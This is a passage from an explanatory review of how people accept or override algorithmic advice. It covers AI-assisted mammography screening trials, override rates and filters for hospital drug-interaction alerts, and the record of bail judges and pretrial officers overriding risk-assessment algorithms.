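*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists, from a total of 119, still read every scan. Each could read it either in a viewer with AI made by Vara, a company that employed some of the paper's authors, or in the usual viewer without AI. The AI group consisted of scans that at least one of the two radiologists read in Vara's viewer.

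The viewer tagged the least suspicious scans, 59 percent of those in the AI group, as normal, and radiologists could see the tag before opening the scan. For the most suspicious 1.5 percent, it showed an alert only if the radiologist first judged the scan normal. The alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept it or keep the original judgement.

In the AI group, 3,959 scans were suspicious enough for an alert. Radiologists had already picked out many of them, so the alert appeared on only 2,233. They accepted 1,077 of these alerts, or 48 percent. Consensus meetings then led to 541 recalls, and more than a third of these women (204) had breast cancer, compared with about one in seven of all women recalled in the AI group.

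The veterinary radiologists who answered first changed their minds far less often. One possible reason is that Vara's alerts were rare and limited to the scans the software scored as most suspicious, whereas the veterinary radiologists saw a figure for every possible finding.

Eisemann and colleagues state that screening would have missed the 204 cancers without the alert, but the other radiologist might have caught some of them. The researchers also don't know how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. They plan to find out through two to three years of follow-up, which would show how many cancers radiologists missed by rejecting correct alerts.

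Radiologists still sent 8,032 of the scans that the AI had tagged as normal to consensus meetings and recalled 1,905 women, of whom 20 had cancer. If nobody had read the tagged scans, the programme would have missed those 20 cancers but spared 1,885 women a false alarm. Eisemann and colleagues simulated this rule and estimated that radiologists would do 57 percent fewer readings and still find 17 percent more cancers than the control group.

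The 20 cancers include only those that radiologists noticed. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the software had classified as normal. At that rate, they would have found about 36 among the 154,891 such scans in the AI group. The tag may have led some radiologists to look less carefully, which would be an omission form of automation bias. But the numbers are small, and radiologists could have moved a tagged scan that worried them to the other viewer.

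### When radiologists choose whether to use the AI

That freedom to switch viewers is the main weakness of PRAIM. Some radiologists used Vara's viewer to read all the scans the AI had tagged normal, then read the rest in their usual software, which handled notes for consensus meetings better and had a useful zoom function. Scans with cancer were therefore more likely to end up in the control group, so a simple comparison of the two groups would understate the AI's performance.

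Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this and had to change their analysis. They gave the most weight to comparisons where a given pair of radiologists, reading scans with a given AI classification (normal or not), were about equally likely to use either viewer.

| Cancers found per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw figures | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| After weighting | 6.7 | 5.7 |

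After weighting, detection was 17.6 percent higher in the AI group (95 percent interval, 5.7 to 30.8 percent), while the recall rate was about the same. More than half of the estimated gain therefore comes from the weighting. Several checks support the weighting. In one, the researchers applied it to a comparison in which the AI could have had no effect, and found a difference of only 0.8 percent. But the interval was about −10 to 12 percent, so this check could have missed a moderate bias.

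The weighting also treated all scans without a normal tag alike, although they ranged from slightly to highly suspicious. Of these scans, 3.7 percent in the AI group and 3.3 percent in the control group were suspicious enough for an alert. Variation between radiologists, which the weighting did take into account, may explain this difference. If it does not, the AI group had somewhat more cancer to find. The 204 cancers found after radiologists accepted an alert, or 0.8 per 1,000 women, are more direct evidence that the software helped.

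In situ cancers also made up more of the increase in detection in PRAIM than in MASAI. In PRAIM, detection of the most common in situ type rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 and detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, though the rise in invasive cancers could be due to chance. Overdiagnosis is therefore a greater concern in PRAIM.

### Replacing a radiologist or adding a reader

In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, two radiologists and an AI read every scan, so the researchers could compare different combinations of readers on the same women. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists could not see the AI's results, and that scans with a high enough AI score went to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected them. Altobelli, Angeletti and colleagues (2025) give the numbers of cancers in *The Future of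 Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, and Sossavi and colleagues give the recall rates.

| Initial reading by | Cancers found | Women recalled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two radiologists | 250 | 2.9% |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 | 2.8% |
| AI alone | 246 | 1.6% |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 | 3.1% |

Replacing one radiologist with AI was at least non-inferior for detection, at 1.04 times the standard rate (interval 1.00 to 1.09). Using the AI alongside both radiologists found eight more cancers than replacing one, but required another reading of every scan and led to roughly 170 more recalls. Radiologists at the consensus meeting still reviewed the scans that the AI selected when it read alone, so the figures for AI alone do not describe screening without people.

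*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on GEMINI, a British study that used a live test and simulations to evaluate an AI called Mia on the scans of 10,889 women in and around Aberdeen in 2023. In the live test, two radiologists read every scan as usual, and Mia's output stayed hidden until they had reached their final decision. If they had cleared a scan that Mia flagged as suspicious, one or more colleagues reviewed it with Mia's output.

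This happened with 1,345 scans. The reviewers recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. Routine reading found another 106 cancers. Radiologists had already discussed and dismissed four of these 11 cases before the AI prompted another look. The live arrangement increased cancer detection by 10 percent, but also increased recalls by 11 percent and readings by 6 percent.

De Vries and colleagues estimated the savings in GEMINI by simulation, using the recorded readings to calculate what would have happened if Mia had replaced the second reader whenever both it and the first reader classified a scan as normal. Combined with the live review, this would have kept the extra 11 cancers, left the recall rate almost unchanged and cut readings by 31 percent if one person did each review, or 19 percent if three did. They compared 17 arrangements, some of which would have reduced recalls but missed one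 or two of the extra cancers.

A simulation of this kind assumes that radiologists would have read the scans the same way if the software had been the second reader. They might have taken more care, or relied on the software to catch what they missed. The figures also leave out about a tenth of the scans sent to Mia, because it was not designed to read them.

### What happens when studies are pooled

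Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies with about a million scans. A ratio of 1 means the same result as conventional reading, and the 95 percent intervals are in brackets.

| Use of AI | Cancers found | Recalls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting scans | 1.02 (0.98 to 1.07) | 0.89 (0.82 to 0.96) |
| Replacing a reader | 0.98 (0.92 to 1.05) | 1.12 (0.90 to 1.39) |
| Marking suspicious areas | 1.31 (0.90 to 1.91) | No clear increase |

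The evidence is strongest for sorting, which reduced recalls and cut initial readings by 44 to 70 percent without reducing detection. The evidence for marks is weakest because it comes from only two studies. Sossavi and colleagues counted MASAI as a study of sorting even though its radiologists also saw marks, so their categories do not fully separate the effects of sorting from those of marks.

Most of the 13 studies were simulations on past scans. When the AI flagged a scan that radiologists had cleared, the woman had not been recalled, so researchers often could not tell whether the AI was right. This may be why the pooled results show no gain in detection, while MASAI and PRAIM, in which radiologists acted on the AI's output, do show one. The search for studies also ended in January 2024, too early to include PRAIM, GEMINI or the full MASAI results.

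A newer meta-analysis, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, pooled MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and the Korean study AI-STREAM. In AI-STREAM, a single radiologist read each scan, and detection was 14 percent higher with AI support. The combined ratio was 1.13, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.55, but the paper advises against using it because the three studies addressed different questions. A hospital should instead look for the study closest to the arrangement it plans to introduce.

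### How much time radiologists save

Cutting readings by 44 percent reduces radiologists' total work by much less. Hovda and colleagues collected staffing figures from all 16 Norwegian breast centres and found that reading screening mammograms took 6.5 person-years in 2024, or 9 percent of the radiologists' total working time. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would reduce this to 4.5 percent. They describe the effect on overall workload as low to moderate, but they may have overestimated it, because they assumed a minute per reading when the measured median was 25 seconds.

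Other screening tasks take longer per case. Norwegian radiologists spent 2.9 person-years on consensus meetings and 6.2 on examining recalled women. If AI raised the recall rate from 3.2 to 5.5 percent, the extra examinations would take more time than the AI saved. By the same figures, AI would save no time overall at a rate of just under 5 percent. The recall rate in MASAI rose far less than in either case.

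Replacing a reader can also create more disagreements for radiologists to settle. In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, a simulation on 275,900 cases, the share of scans needing a further decision rose from 3.3 to 12.3 percent, though the total human workload still fell by 30 to 45 percent. In *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, a Danish simulation, the researchers expected more cancers to be missed if the software replaced the second reader rather than the first, because the second readers were more experienced and more accurate.

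None of these studies directly measured the time saved. PRAIM recorded average reading times of 39 seconds for scans tagged normal and 67 seconds for the others, but scans tagged normal are probably easier to read even without the tag, and the researchers could not time the control group.

### Why AI may help more here than in the laboratory

The results differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues found an average loss when they compared people working with AI against the better of the person or AI alone. MASAI, PRAIM and GEMINI compared AI-supported screening with radiologists working without AI, so their results are evidence of augmentation rather than complementarity. ScreenTrustCAD also included the AI's reading alone. One radiologist and the AI together found 15 more cancers than the AI alone, but with almost twice the recall rate, so this is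 not a clear case of complementarity either.

The consensus meeting in screening is also a safeguard that most laboratory tasks lack, because colleagues can still dismiss an alert that a radiologist wrongly accepted. In PRAIM, about half of the accepted alerts did not lead to a recall.

The other explanations are conjecture, because no trial has tested them separately. One is that reviewers can quickly check a mark on a scan. GEMINI's reviewers spent less than 30 seconds on 63 percent of the scans Mia had flagged, and they dismissed 96 percent of all the flags. In more than half of those dismissals, earlier scans showed that the area had not changed, which gave the reviewers evidence for judging Mia's advice.

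Delaying the AI's advice may also help. Eisemann and colleagues believe that holding back the alert limits automation bias. MASAI's radiologists saw the risk score from the start, but they read each scan before turning on the AI's marks. Either arrangement might protect radiologists from wrong suggestions like those in the earlier mammogram experiment, but neither study compared early with late advice.

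Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to use the AI better because they found out which recalled women had cancer. Detection was 20 percent higher with AI among the first 80,000 women and 29 percent higher in the whole trial. Those results imply about 94 cancers in the AI group and 59 in the control group among the last 26,000 women. The larger gap fits a learning effect, but with so few cancers it could also be chance. The feedback is also incomplete because it covers only recalled women. Radiologists may not learn for years, if at all, about a cancer they missed.

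Lång and colleagues warn that good trial results might lead radiologists to come to rely too heavily on AI. A programme could watch for this by slipping scans with known cancers and low AI scores into the ordinary list and recording how often radiologists find the cancers.

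## Override rules for drug-safety alerts in hospitals

The record of overrides is much longer for prescription-checking software than for AI in breast screening. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, the earliest using alerts from 2000. Most of this software uses fixed rules rather than machine learning. It compares each order with the patient's record and a database of rules, such as a list of drugs that are dangerous together. The studies are therefore evidence of how doctors respond to warnings and override rules, but not of how accurate AI would be at the same job.

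### One alert from order to log

Suppose a patient takes warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and a doctor orders the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Together the two drugs make bleeding much more likely. The software finds the pair on its list of drug interactions and shows a warning before the order goes through. The doctor can cancel the order or override the warning. Many systems require the doctor to give a reason for overriding, either by picking one from a menu, such as "will monitor", or by typing one. The system logs the alert, the choice and the reason, and researchers calculate override rates from these logs.

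Override logs don't capture some useful responses to alerts. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* points out that a doctor may continue with an order and later stop one of the drugs or order an ECG. The log still counts this as an override, even though the alert worked.

Hospitals can make an alert easier or harder to override.

| Form of alert | What the doctor must do to continue |
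| --- | --- |
| Passive notice | Nothing |
| Alert that can be dismissed (soft stop) | Close it |
| Alert that requires a reason | Choose or type a reason |
| Hard stop | The order is blocked, sometimes with an exception such as phoning a pharmacist |

Studies define "hard stop" differently. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses the term for any alert that a prescriber must answer before moving on. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* uses it only for alerts that prevent a dangerous order from going ahead. A study of hard stops may therefore concern alerts that require a response but don't block the order.

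A hospital can also combine several forms. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025) describes the rule-based software at Erlangen University Hospital in Germany, which has 19 types of check. The hospital allowed four to interrupt doctors, showed the results of three only on request and switched off the other 12.

### Override rates and expert reviews

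Doctors override most drug alerts. Poly and colleagues found override rates from 46 to 96 percent. Two newer meta-analyses estimated the rate for alerts about interactions between drugs. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and put it at 90 percent (95 percent interval, 85 to 95). O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) put it at 79.8 percent (73.0 to 86.7) in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

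Experts judged whether overrides were appropriate by reading the patients' records. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a researcher compared 300 overrides with written criteria, a senior doctor then reviewed each case, and a third reviewer helped settle disagreements. The first two reviewers almost always agreed, which means they applied the criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be too strict or too lenient.

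Studies differ widely on how often overrides are appropriate. Among the studies that Poly and colleagues list, reviewers judged at least 83 percent of allergy-alert overrides appropriate wherever they rated them separately. For drug interactions, one intensive-care study found no appropriate overrides and another found 84 percent. These differences probably reflect which alerts the hospitals chose and what criteria the reviewers used, as well as the doctors' judgement.

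Even prescribers who override alerts very often can have good reasons. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 primary-care prescribers who overrode drug-interaction alerts most often. Reviewers considered 68 percent of the overrides appropriate.

### Why most overrides can be right

Most overrides will be correct if most alerts are false alarms. At Erlangen, the software produced 1,799 alerts for 160 patients. Pharmacists checked 647 of them, including all that the software classed as severe, and decided that 105 mattered for the patient. That is 16 percent of the alerts they checked and 6 percent of the total, although some unchecked alerts may have mattered too. A typical false alarm concerned candesartan and spironolactone, which together can raise potassium to a dangerous level. The warning was medically correct but irrelevant to a patient whose potassium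 was normal.

In this example, 60 of 1,000 alerts are true alarms. A careful doctor heeds 80 percent of the true alarms and, to be safe, 10 percent of the false ones. A second doctor overrides at almost the same rate, but at random. In the last row, the hospital has removed 700 false alarms and the careful doctor responds as before.

| | Alerts | Overrides | Overrides that are right | True alarms overridden |
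| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful doctor | 1,000 | 858 (86%) | 846 (99%) | 12 |
| Random doctor | 1,000 | 860 (86%) | 808 (94%) | 52 |
| Careful doctor, fewer false alarms | 300 | 228 (76%) | 216 (95%) | 12 |

The random doctor is right in 94 percent of overrides but misses more than four times as many true alarms as the careful one. Removing false alarms lowers the careful doctor's share of appropriate overrides from 99 to 95 percent, although the doctor is no worse and the patients are no less safe. This share therefore depends heavily on the quality of the alerts. As in the ear study, a hospital that wants to judge its doctors has to check the advice they accepted as well as their overrides. A cap on overrides would make little sense here, because it would force doctors to act on false alarms.

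A lack of alerts does not guarantee safety. Of the 244 changes that Erlangen's pharmacists proposed, 158 were unrelated to any alert. A doctor who assumed that no alert meant no problem would have missed the problems behind those 158 changes.

### Poor alerts, fatigue and sound judgement

Alert fatigue occurs when people see so many irrelevant warnings that they begin to ignore relevant ones too. Researchers often infer it from a high override rate, but poor alerts and good judgement can also produce a high rate. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition of fatigue, which was the number of alerts.

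Ray and colleagues suggest comparing types of alert. If doctors have stopped reading alerts, they should override all types about equally often. One outpatient study in the review by Poly and colleagues shows a different pattern. Doctors overrode 77 percent of allergy alerts and 60 percent of interaction alerts, but reviewers approved 92 percent of the allergy overrides and only 12 percent of the interaction overrides. These doctors seem to have underestimated interactions in particular. Showing the severity of an interaction more clearly might help them more than cutting the number of alerts. To detect alert fatigue, Ray and colleagues recommend tracking whether appropriate responses fall below an established baseline and stay there.

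Some overrides result from faulty design. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert meant for doctors admitting patients to hospital. It also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record, and the clinician's only sensible response was to dismiss it.

Other overrides seem to depend on what prescribers know about the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Prescribers overrode only 37 percent of these warnings. The rate was 60 percent when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and, by the published counts, 4 percent when the patient had not. Past use is reasonable to consider, but it does not guarantee that the next course will be safe.

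Alerts can be useful even if doctors override most of them, because the few they heed may lead them to change dangerous prescriptions. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) found that alerts improved prescribing in 58 of 69 studies, but in only eight of 13 randomised trials. Few studies measured whether patients did better, and most studies fell short on basic quality criteria.

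### The trial of a near-hard stop

Hospitals could instead make dangerous orders hard to place. Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania and his colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, published in 2010, on orders for warfarin together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the trial began in August 2006 at two Philadelphia hospitals and involved 1,981 clinicians, nearly all of them resident doctors. For half of the clinicians, a pop-up window blocked the order. They could get past it only by recording that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular type of pneumonia, or by phoning the pharmacist. For the other half, a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the combination, as usual.

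The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 57.2 percent of 194 alerts with the near-hard stop and 13.5 percent of 148 alerts in the control group.

But four patients in the near-hard-stop group who needed one of the drugs received it late. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reports that none of the four came to harm, but the ethics board ended the trial after six months. The board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the alert was so obviously going to work that withholding it from the control group would be unethical.

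The near-hard stop led to the desired response for 111 of the 194 alerts, about 85 more than the control group's rate would have produced, but it also caused four known delays. Whether the benefit outweighed these delays depends on how many serious bleeds the stop prevented, which the main measure does not capture. That measure also counts a blocked order as a success even when the patient needed the drug.

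Strom had chosen one of the "very, very few" interactions he considered proven to matter. Blocking orders over weaker warnings would probably cause more delays for each injury prevented. An emergency exception would need to be quick, and the hospital would have to check for delayed treatment as well as changed prescriptions. After the trial, the two hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call.

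Requiring prescribers to answer an alert, without blocking the order, may accomplish little. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested this for warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*. An alert that prescribers had to answer worked no better than a passive one (odds ratio 1.22, where 1 means no difference; confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16).

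### What the required reasons reveal

Requiring a reason could still be worthwhile if hospitals learned from it why doctors reject an alert, but most reasons doctors give are stock answers. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* gives the reasons recorded for 6,551 overrides at one hospital.

| Recorded reason | Share of overrides |
| --- | --- |
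| Will monitor as recommended | 33.0% |
| Will adjust the dose as recommended | 27.1% |
| Patient has tolerated the combination before | 25.7% |
| None | 13% |
| Typed by the doctor | 0.6% |

The record was worse at two Saudi hospitals, where users overrode 95 percent of 4.4 million alerts and gave no reason for 37.7 percent (*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*). Of the reasons they typed, 68 percent were nonsense. Requiring users to type a reason would probably produce more nonsense, since users who see hundreds of alerts have a strong incentive to enter whatever closes the window.

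Some stock answers are easier for a hospital to verify than others. It can look up whether a patient has taken a combination before, but "will monitor" only promises future action, and O'Sullivan and colleagues found that such answers reveal little about alert fatigue. "Will monitor" would be more useful if choosing it opened an order for the relevant blood test, because the hospital could then count how often doctors carried out the monitoring. The pneumonia exception in the Philadelphia trial was more informative than most menu items because it named a specific medical purpose that a pharmacist could check.

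### Machine learning as a filter

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to switch off weak rules. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Best Practices for Reducing Unnecessary Medication Alerts* (2025) advises hospitals to limit drug-interaction alerts to severe risks. But Erlangen still had a median of nine alerts per patient after switching off most types of check. This is one reason researchers hope machine learning can pick out the alerts that matter for a particular patient.

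*The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) found ten studies of AI systems for this purpose. By May 2023, hospitals had put only two of the systems into practice, and nobody had validated any of them on data from another institution. One of the ten studies, by Liu and colleagues (2022), predicted how users would respond to 3.5 million alerts. Its best model could have hidden 54 percent of the alerts while still showing at least 99 percent of those that users had acted on.

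Reported acceptance is far higher for newer systems than for rule-based ones. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, a 2025 study, describes MedGuard, which raised alerts on 2.28 percent of 438,596 prescriptions. Doctors accepted 56.55 percent of its recommendations. Some recommendations were only to add a missing diagnosis to the record, which is easier to accept than a change of drug. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that patients were safer.

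Acceptance per alert also doesn't show how many prescriptions change in total. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) states that MedAware, a machine-learning system at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's rule-based system and caused over eight times as many prescribing changes. The figures Graafsma and colleagues give for the original 2019 study suggest that the comparison of prescribing changes is per alert rather than in total.

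| | Rule-based system | MedAware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alerts per 10,000 prescriptions | 3,710 | 40 |
| Alerts that changed practice | 5.3% | 43% |
| Implied changes per 10,000 prescriptions | about 197 | about 17 |

MedAware interrupted doctors far less than the rule-based system did, but the rule-based system led to more than ten times as many changes. The two systems check for partly different problems and can run together, but a hospital that replaced the rules with MedAware could lose many useful warnings.

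A filter trained on past overrides has a more basic problem, because it learns what doctors did, whether or not they were right. Even a model that predicted overrides perfectly would repeat the doctors' errors. In the outpatient study, reviewers approved only 12 percent of interaction overrides, so a model that learned to hide the kinds of alerts doctors overrode would mostly have hidden warnings they should have heeded. Doctors can't respond to hidden alerts, so the log would not show the mistake.

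Researchers disagree about how much to trust override data. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes using overrides to train clinical AI in chronic care, where doctors see the same patients repeatedly and results appear within weeks or months. Those results could help separate good overrides from bad ones, but the approach remains a proposal. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that models trained on users' responses may perpetuate poor decisions. It instead looks for records that the patient has tolerated the drug, which are evidence about the patient rather than the doctor's habits. *Using machine learning to predict pharmaceutical interventions during medication prescription review* (2025) predicts when a pharmacist would intervene. This avoids treating the prescriber's response as the right answer, although pharmacists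 also make mistakes.

Hospitals can also use override records to improve the alert rules rather than to filter alerts directly. VUMC's *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024) describes a model that researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center built to predict which alerts staff would dismiss. The researchers then examined how it made its predictions to suggest improvements to the rules. Pharmacists can check a proposed rule before the hospital adopts it, which is harder with a filter that makes a new prediction for every order.

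There is still little evidence from more than one hospital on using machine learning to suppress drug-safety alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review from July 2026, describes the method as feasible, but only on the basis of single-site studies. A hospital that tries it could first run the filter without hiding any alerts and have pharmacists review a random sample of those it would have hidden. After switching the filter on, the hospital should keep reviewing a random sample of hidden alerts, because doctors can't report a warning they never saw.

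## Overrides by judges, social workers and education staff

Overrides in courts and public agencies are harder to check than a doctor's override of a drug alert, which a pharmacist can compare with the patient's record. The decision itself often prevents anyone from seeing the outcome that would show whether it was right. If a judge rejects a recommendation to release a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court. Studies that partly get around this problem have reached different results. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimate that 90 percent of the bail judges in one American city did worse than the court's algorithm when they overrode it. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, found that child-protection teams in Colorado protected children better with a risk score than without it. They argue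 that the teams also did better than the algorithm would have done alone.

### Outcomes that the decision hides

A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In many US courts, an algorithm estimates the chance that the defendant, if released, will miss a court date or be arrested again. Researchers call either event misconduct.

Suppose that a judge and an algorithm would each release 80 of the same 100 defendants, but not the same 80.

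| Who would release them | Defendants | Misconduct if released |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 70 | 9 |
| Only the judge | 10 | 3 |
| Only the algorithm | 10 | Unknown |
| Neither | 10 | Unknown |

The judge's misconduct rate is 12 out of 80, or 15 percent. The algorithm's rate could be anything from 9 to 19 out of 80, or 11 to 24 percent, because the judge jailed the ten defendants whom only the algorithm would have released, so their outcomes are unknown. Outcomes are selectively observed when a decision determines which ones researchers can see. Researchers could estimate the missing outcomes from those of released defendants with the same scores, but the judge may have jailed the ten for good reasons that the scores leave out.

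Similarly, if nobody visits a family after a report of abuse, the child-protection agency may never learn whether the child was in danger.

Angelova and colleagues narrowed the gap by using the court's rota. About 60 judges took turns staffing the court day and night, so defendants were assigned a judge largely by chance. Researchers call this quasi-random assignment because the choice of judge is unrelated to how risky the defendant is, even though nobody draws lots.

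Every judge therefore sees a similar mix of defendants. If one judge released everybody with a score below some cutoff, the misconduct rate among them would show the risk for the whole group, including people whom other judges would have jailed. Where no judge did so, Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They drew the best-fitting line and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent. The estimated misconduct rate at that point was 14.7 percent for all defendants and 13.8 percent for those whom the algorithm recommended releasing.

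Repeating this at many cutoffs gave the misconduct rate the algorithm would have produced at any release rate. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, because a strict judge might otherwise have looked skilful just for releasing few people.

Without the quasi-random assignment, the data would have been compatible with anything from 0 to 98 percent of judges doing worse than the algorithm. The method still depends on extending the line correctly. As a check, Angelova and colleagues extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst possible outcomes among the remaining defendants. They found that at least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

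### What distinguished the better judges

The 62 judges in the study decided 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. They overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release a defendant and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain one.

On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10 percent did better. The abstract of the journal version by Angelova and colleagues gives both figures. Sixty-nine percent of the judges did worse than random selection would have done. The court's algorithm was a simple points system, and 95 percent of judges did worse than a more sophisticated algorithm that the researchers built.

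The judges released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those released committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7 percent if the court had released everyone. These figures imply that only about 9 percent of the people the judges jailed would have committed misconduct if released. That estimate is very uncertain, because the calculation magnifies any error in the 14.7 percent about sixfold, but it provides no evidence that the judges were jailing the riskiest defendants.

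These results describe each judge's decisions as a whole, so they do not mean that 90 percent of overrides were wrong. The share of better judges has a standard error of 6 points, so it could be close to zero or above 20 percent. However, the differences between judges persisted. Judges whose estimated misconduct rate was 1 point above the algorithm's in the first half of their cases were, on average, 0.69 points above it in the second half.

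Angelova and colleagues split judges into two groups to find out what the better ones did differently. The low-skill group contained judges with at least a 90 percent probability of doing worse than the algorithm. The high-skill group contained the rest, so it may include some judges who did slightly worse than the algorithm. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often. Experience, politics, race, gender and a law degree did not predict a judge's group, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

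High-skill and low-skill judges used the facts available to the algorithm, such as age and criminal record, in almost the same way. Angelova and colleagues trained models to imitate each group's decisions from these facts alone, and the models performed about equally well. The high-skill judges did better than the model that imitated them, while the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups therefore probably came from private information, meaning facts that a judge has but the algorithm does not.

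The judges' written reports contained some of this information. Low-skill judges were less likely than high-skill ones to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release defendants when the reports listed aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. Among defendants with the same risk score, low-skill judges set money bail 10 percentage points more often, while high-skill judges more often required supervision or imposed drug and alcohol conditions.

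Low-skill judges also reacted more to dramatic cases. After a hearing about an unrelated defendant who had allegedly committed a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. High-skill judges showed no detectable change. In a small survey of 28 of the judges about money bail, high-skill judges gave more weight than low-skill judges to mental health, drug problems and finances, and less to race. Angelova and colleagues describe all their evidence on the reasons for the difference as suggestive.

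### Recommendations without new predictions

A risk level of "moderate" is a prediction, while "do not set money bail" is a recommendation, and somebody has to decide which risk levels should lead to it. Courts usually introduce the two together, so most studies cannot separate their effects. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used a policy change in Kentucky that came close to separating them.

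In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges not set money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges already had defendants' risk levels, and the state did not change how it calculated them. Decisions without money bail rose by about 50 percent for low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to high-risk defendants.

Part of this rise occurred because the new policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. To estimate how often judges had already used it, Albright examined their earlier decisions at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changed but the recommendation did not. These decisions suggested that judges had used the risk level in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent for defendants near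 the boundary between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors, even though judges learned nothing new about them from the risk level.

Albright argues that a recommendation reduces the judge's liability, because if a released defendant commits a crime, some of the blame falls on whoever designed the recommendation. The results fit this explanation, but court records do not show judges' motives. Some judges may instead have taken the recommendation as a statement of what the state wanted.

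Judges overrode the Kentucky recommendations in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, according to an analysis by Albright that Lee and colleagues describe.

A randomised trial by Imai and colleagues found a much weaker response to the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial score based on nine risk factors. According to Lee and colleagues, giving judges the score had little overall effect on their decisions or on defendants' later behaviour. Grimon and Mills point out that the trial evaluated only one judge, so it is a poor guide to how others would respond. But *Man and Machine*, a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), also concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

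Judges can differ widely in how they respond to recommendations even when the average effect is small. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, report that 15 percent of judges followed release recommendations less than 40 percent of the time, while 22 percent followed them more than 70 percent of the time. Judges who usually followed the recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as those who seldom did, but their defendants were no more likely to reoffend, and racial disparities in detention were smaller. If the two groups of judges saw similar defendants, many of the overrides of release recommendations kept people in jail without making the public safer.

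Court records may also miss overrides that happen before a case reaches the judge. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work, most of them in Virginia. Officers there can formally override a recommendation if they give the court a written reason. However, many pretrial workers acknowledged changing the algorithm's inputs or its result, sometimes without leaving a digital trace. One officer, for example, thought informal work should count as employment. Officers also suspected that jail staff falsely reported that defendants had declined an interview, which left those defendants without a score. A judge who appears to follow the algorithm may therefore be following an officer's judgement.

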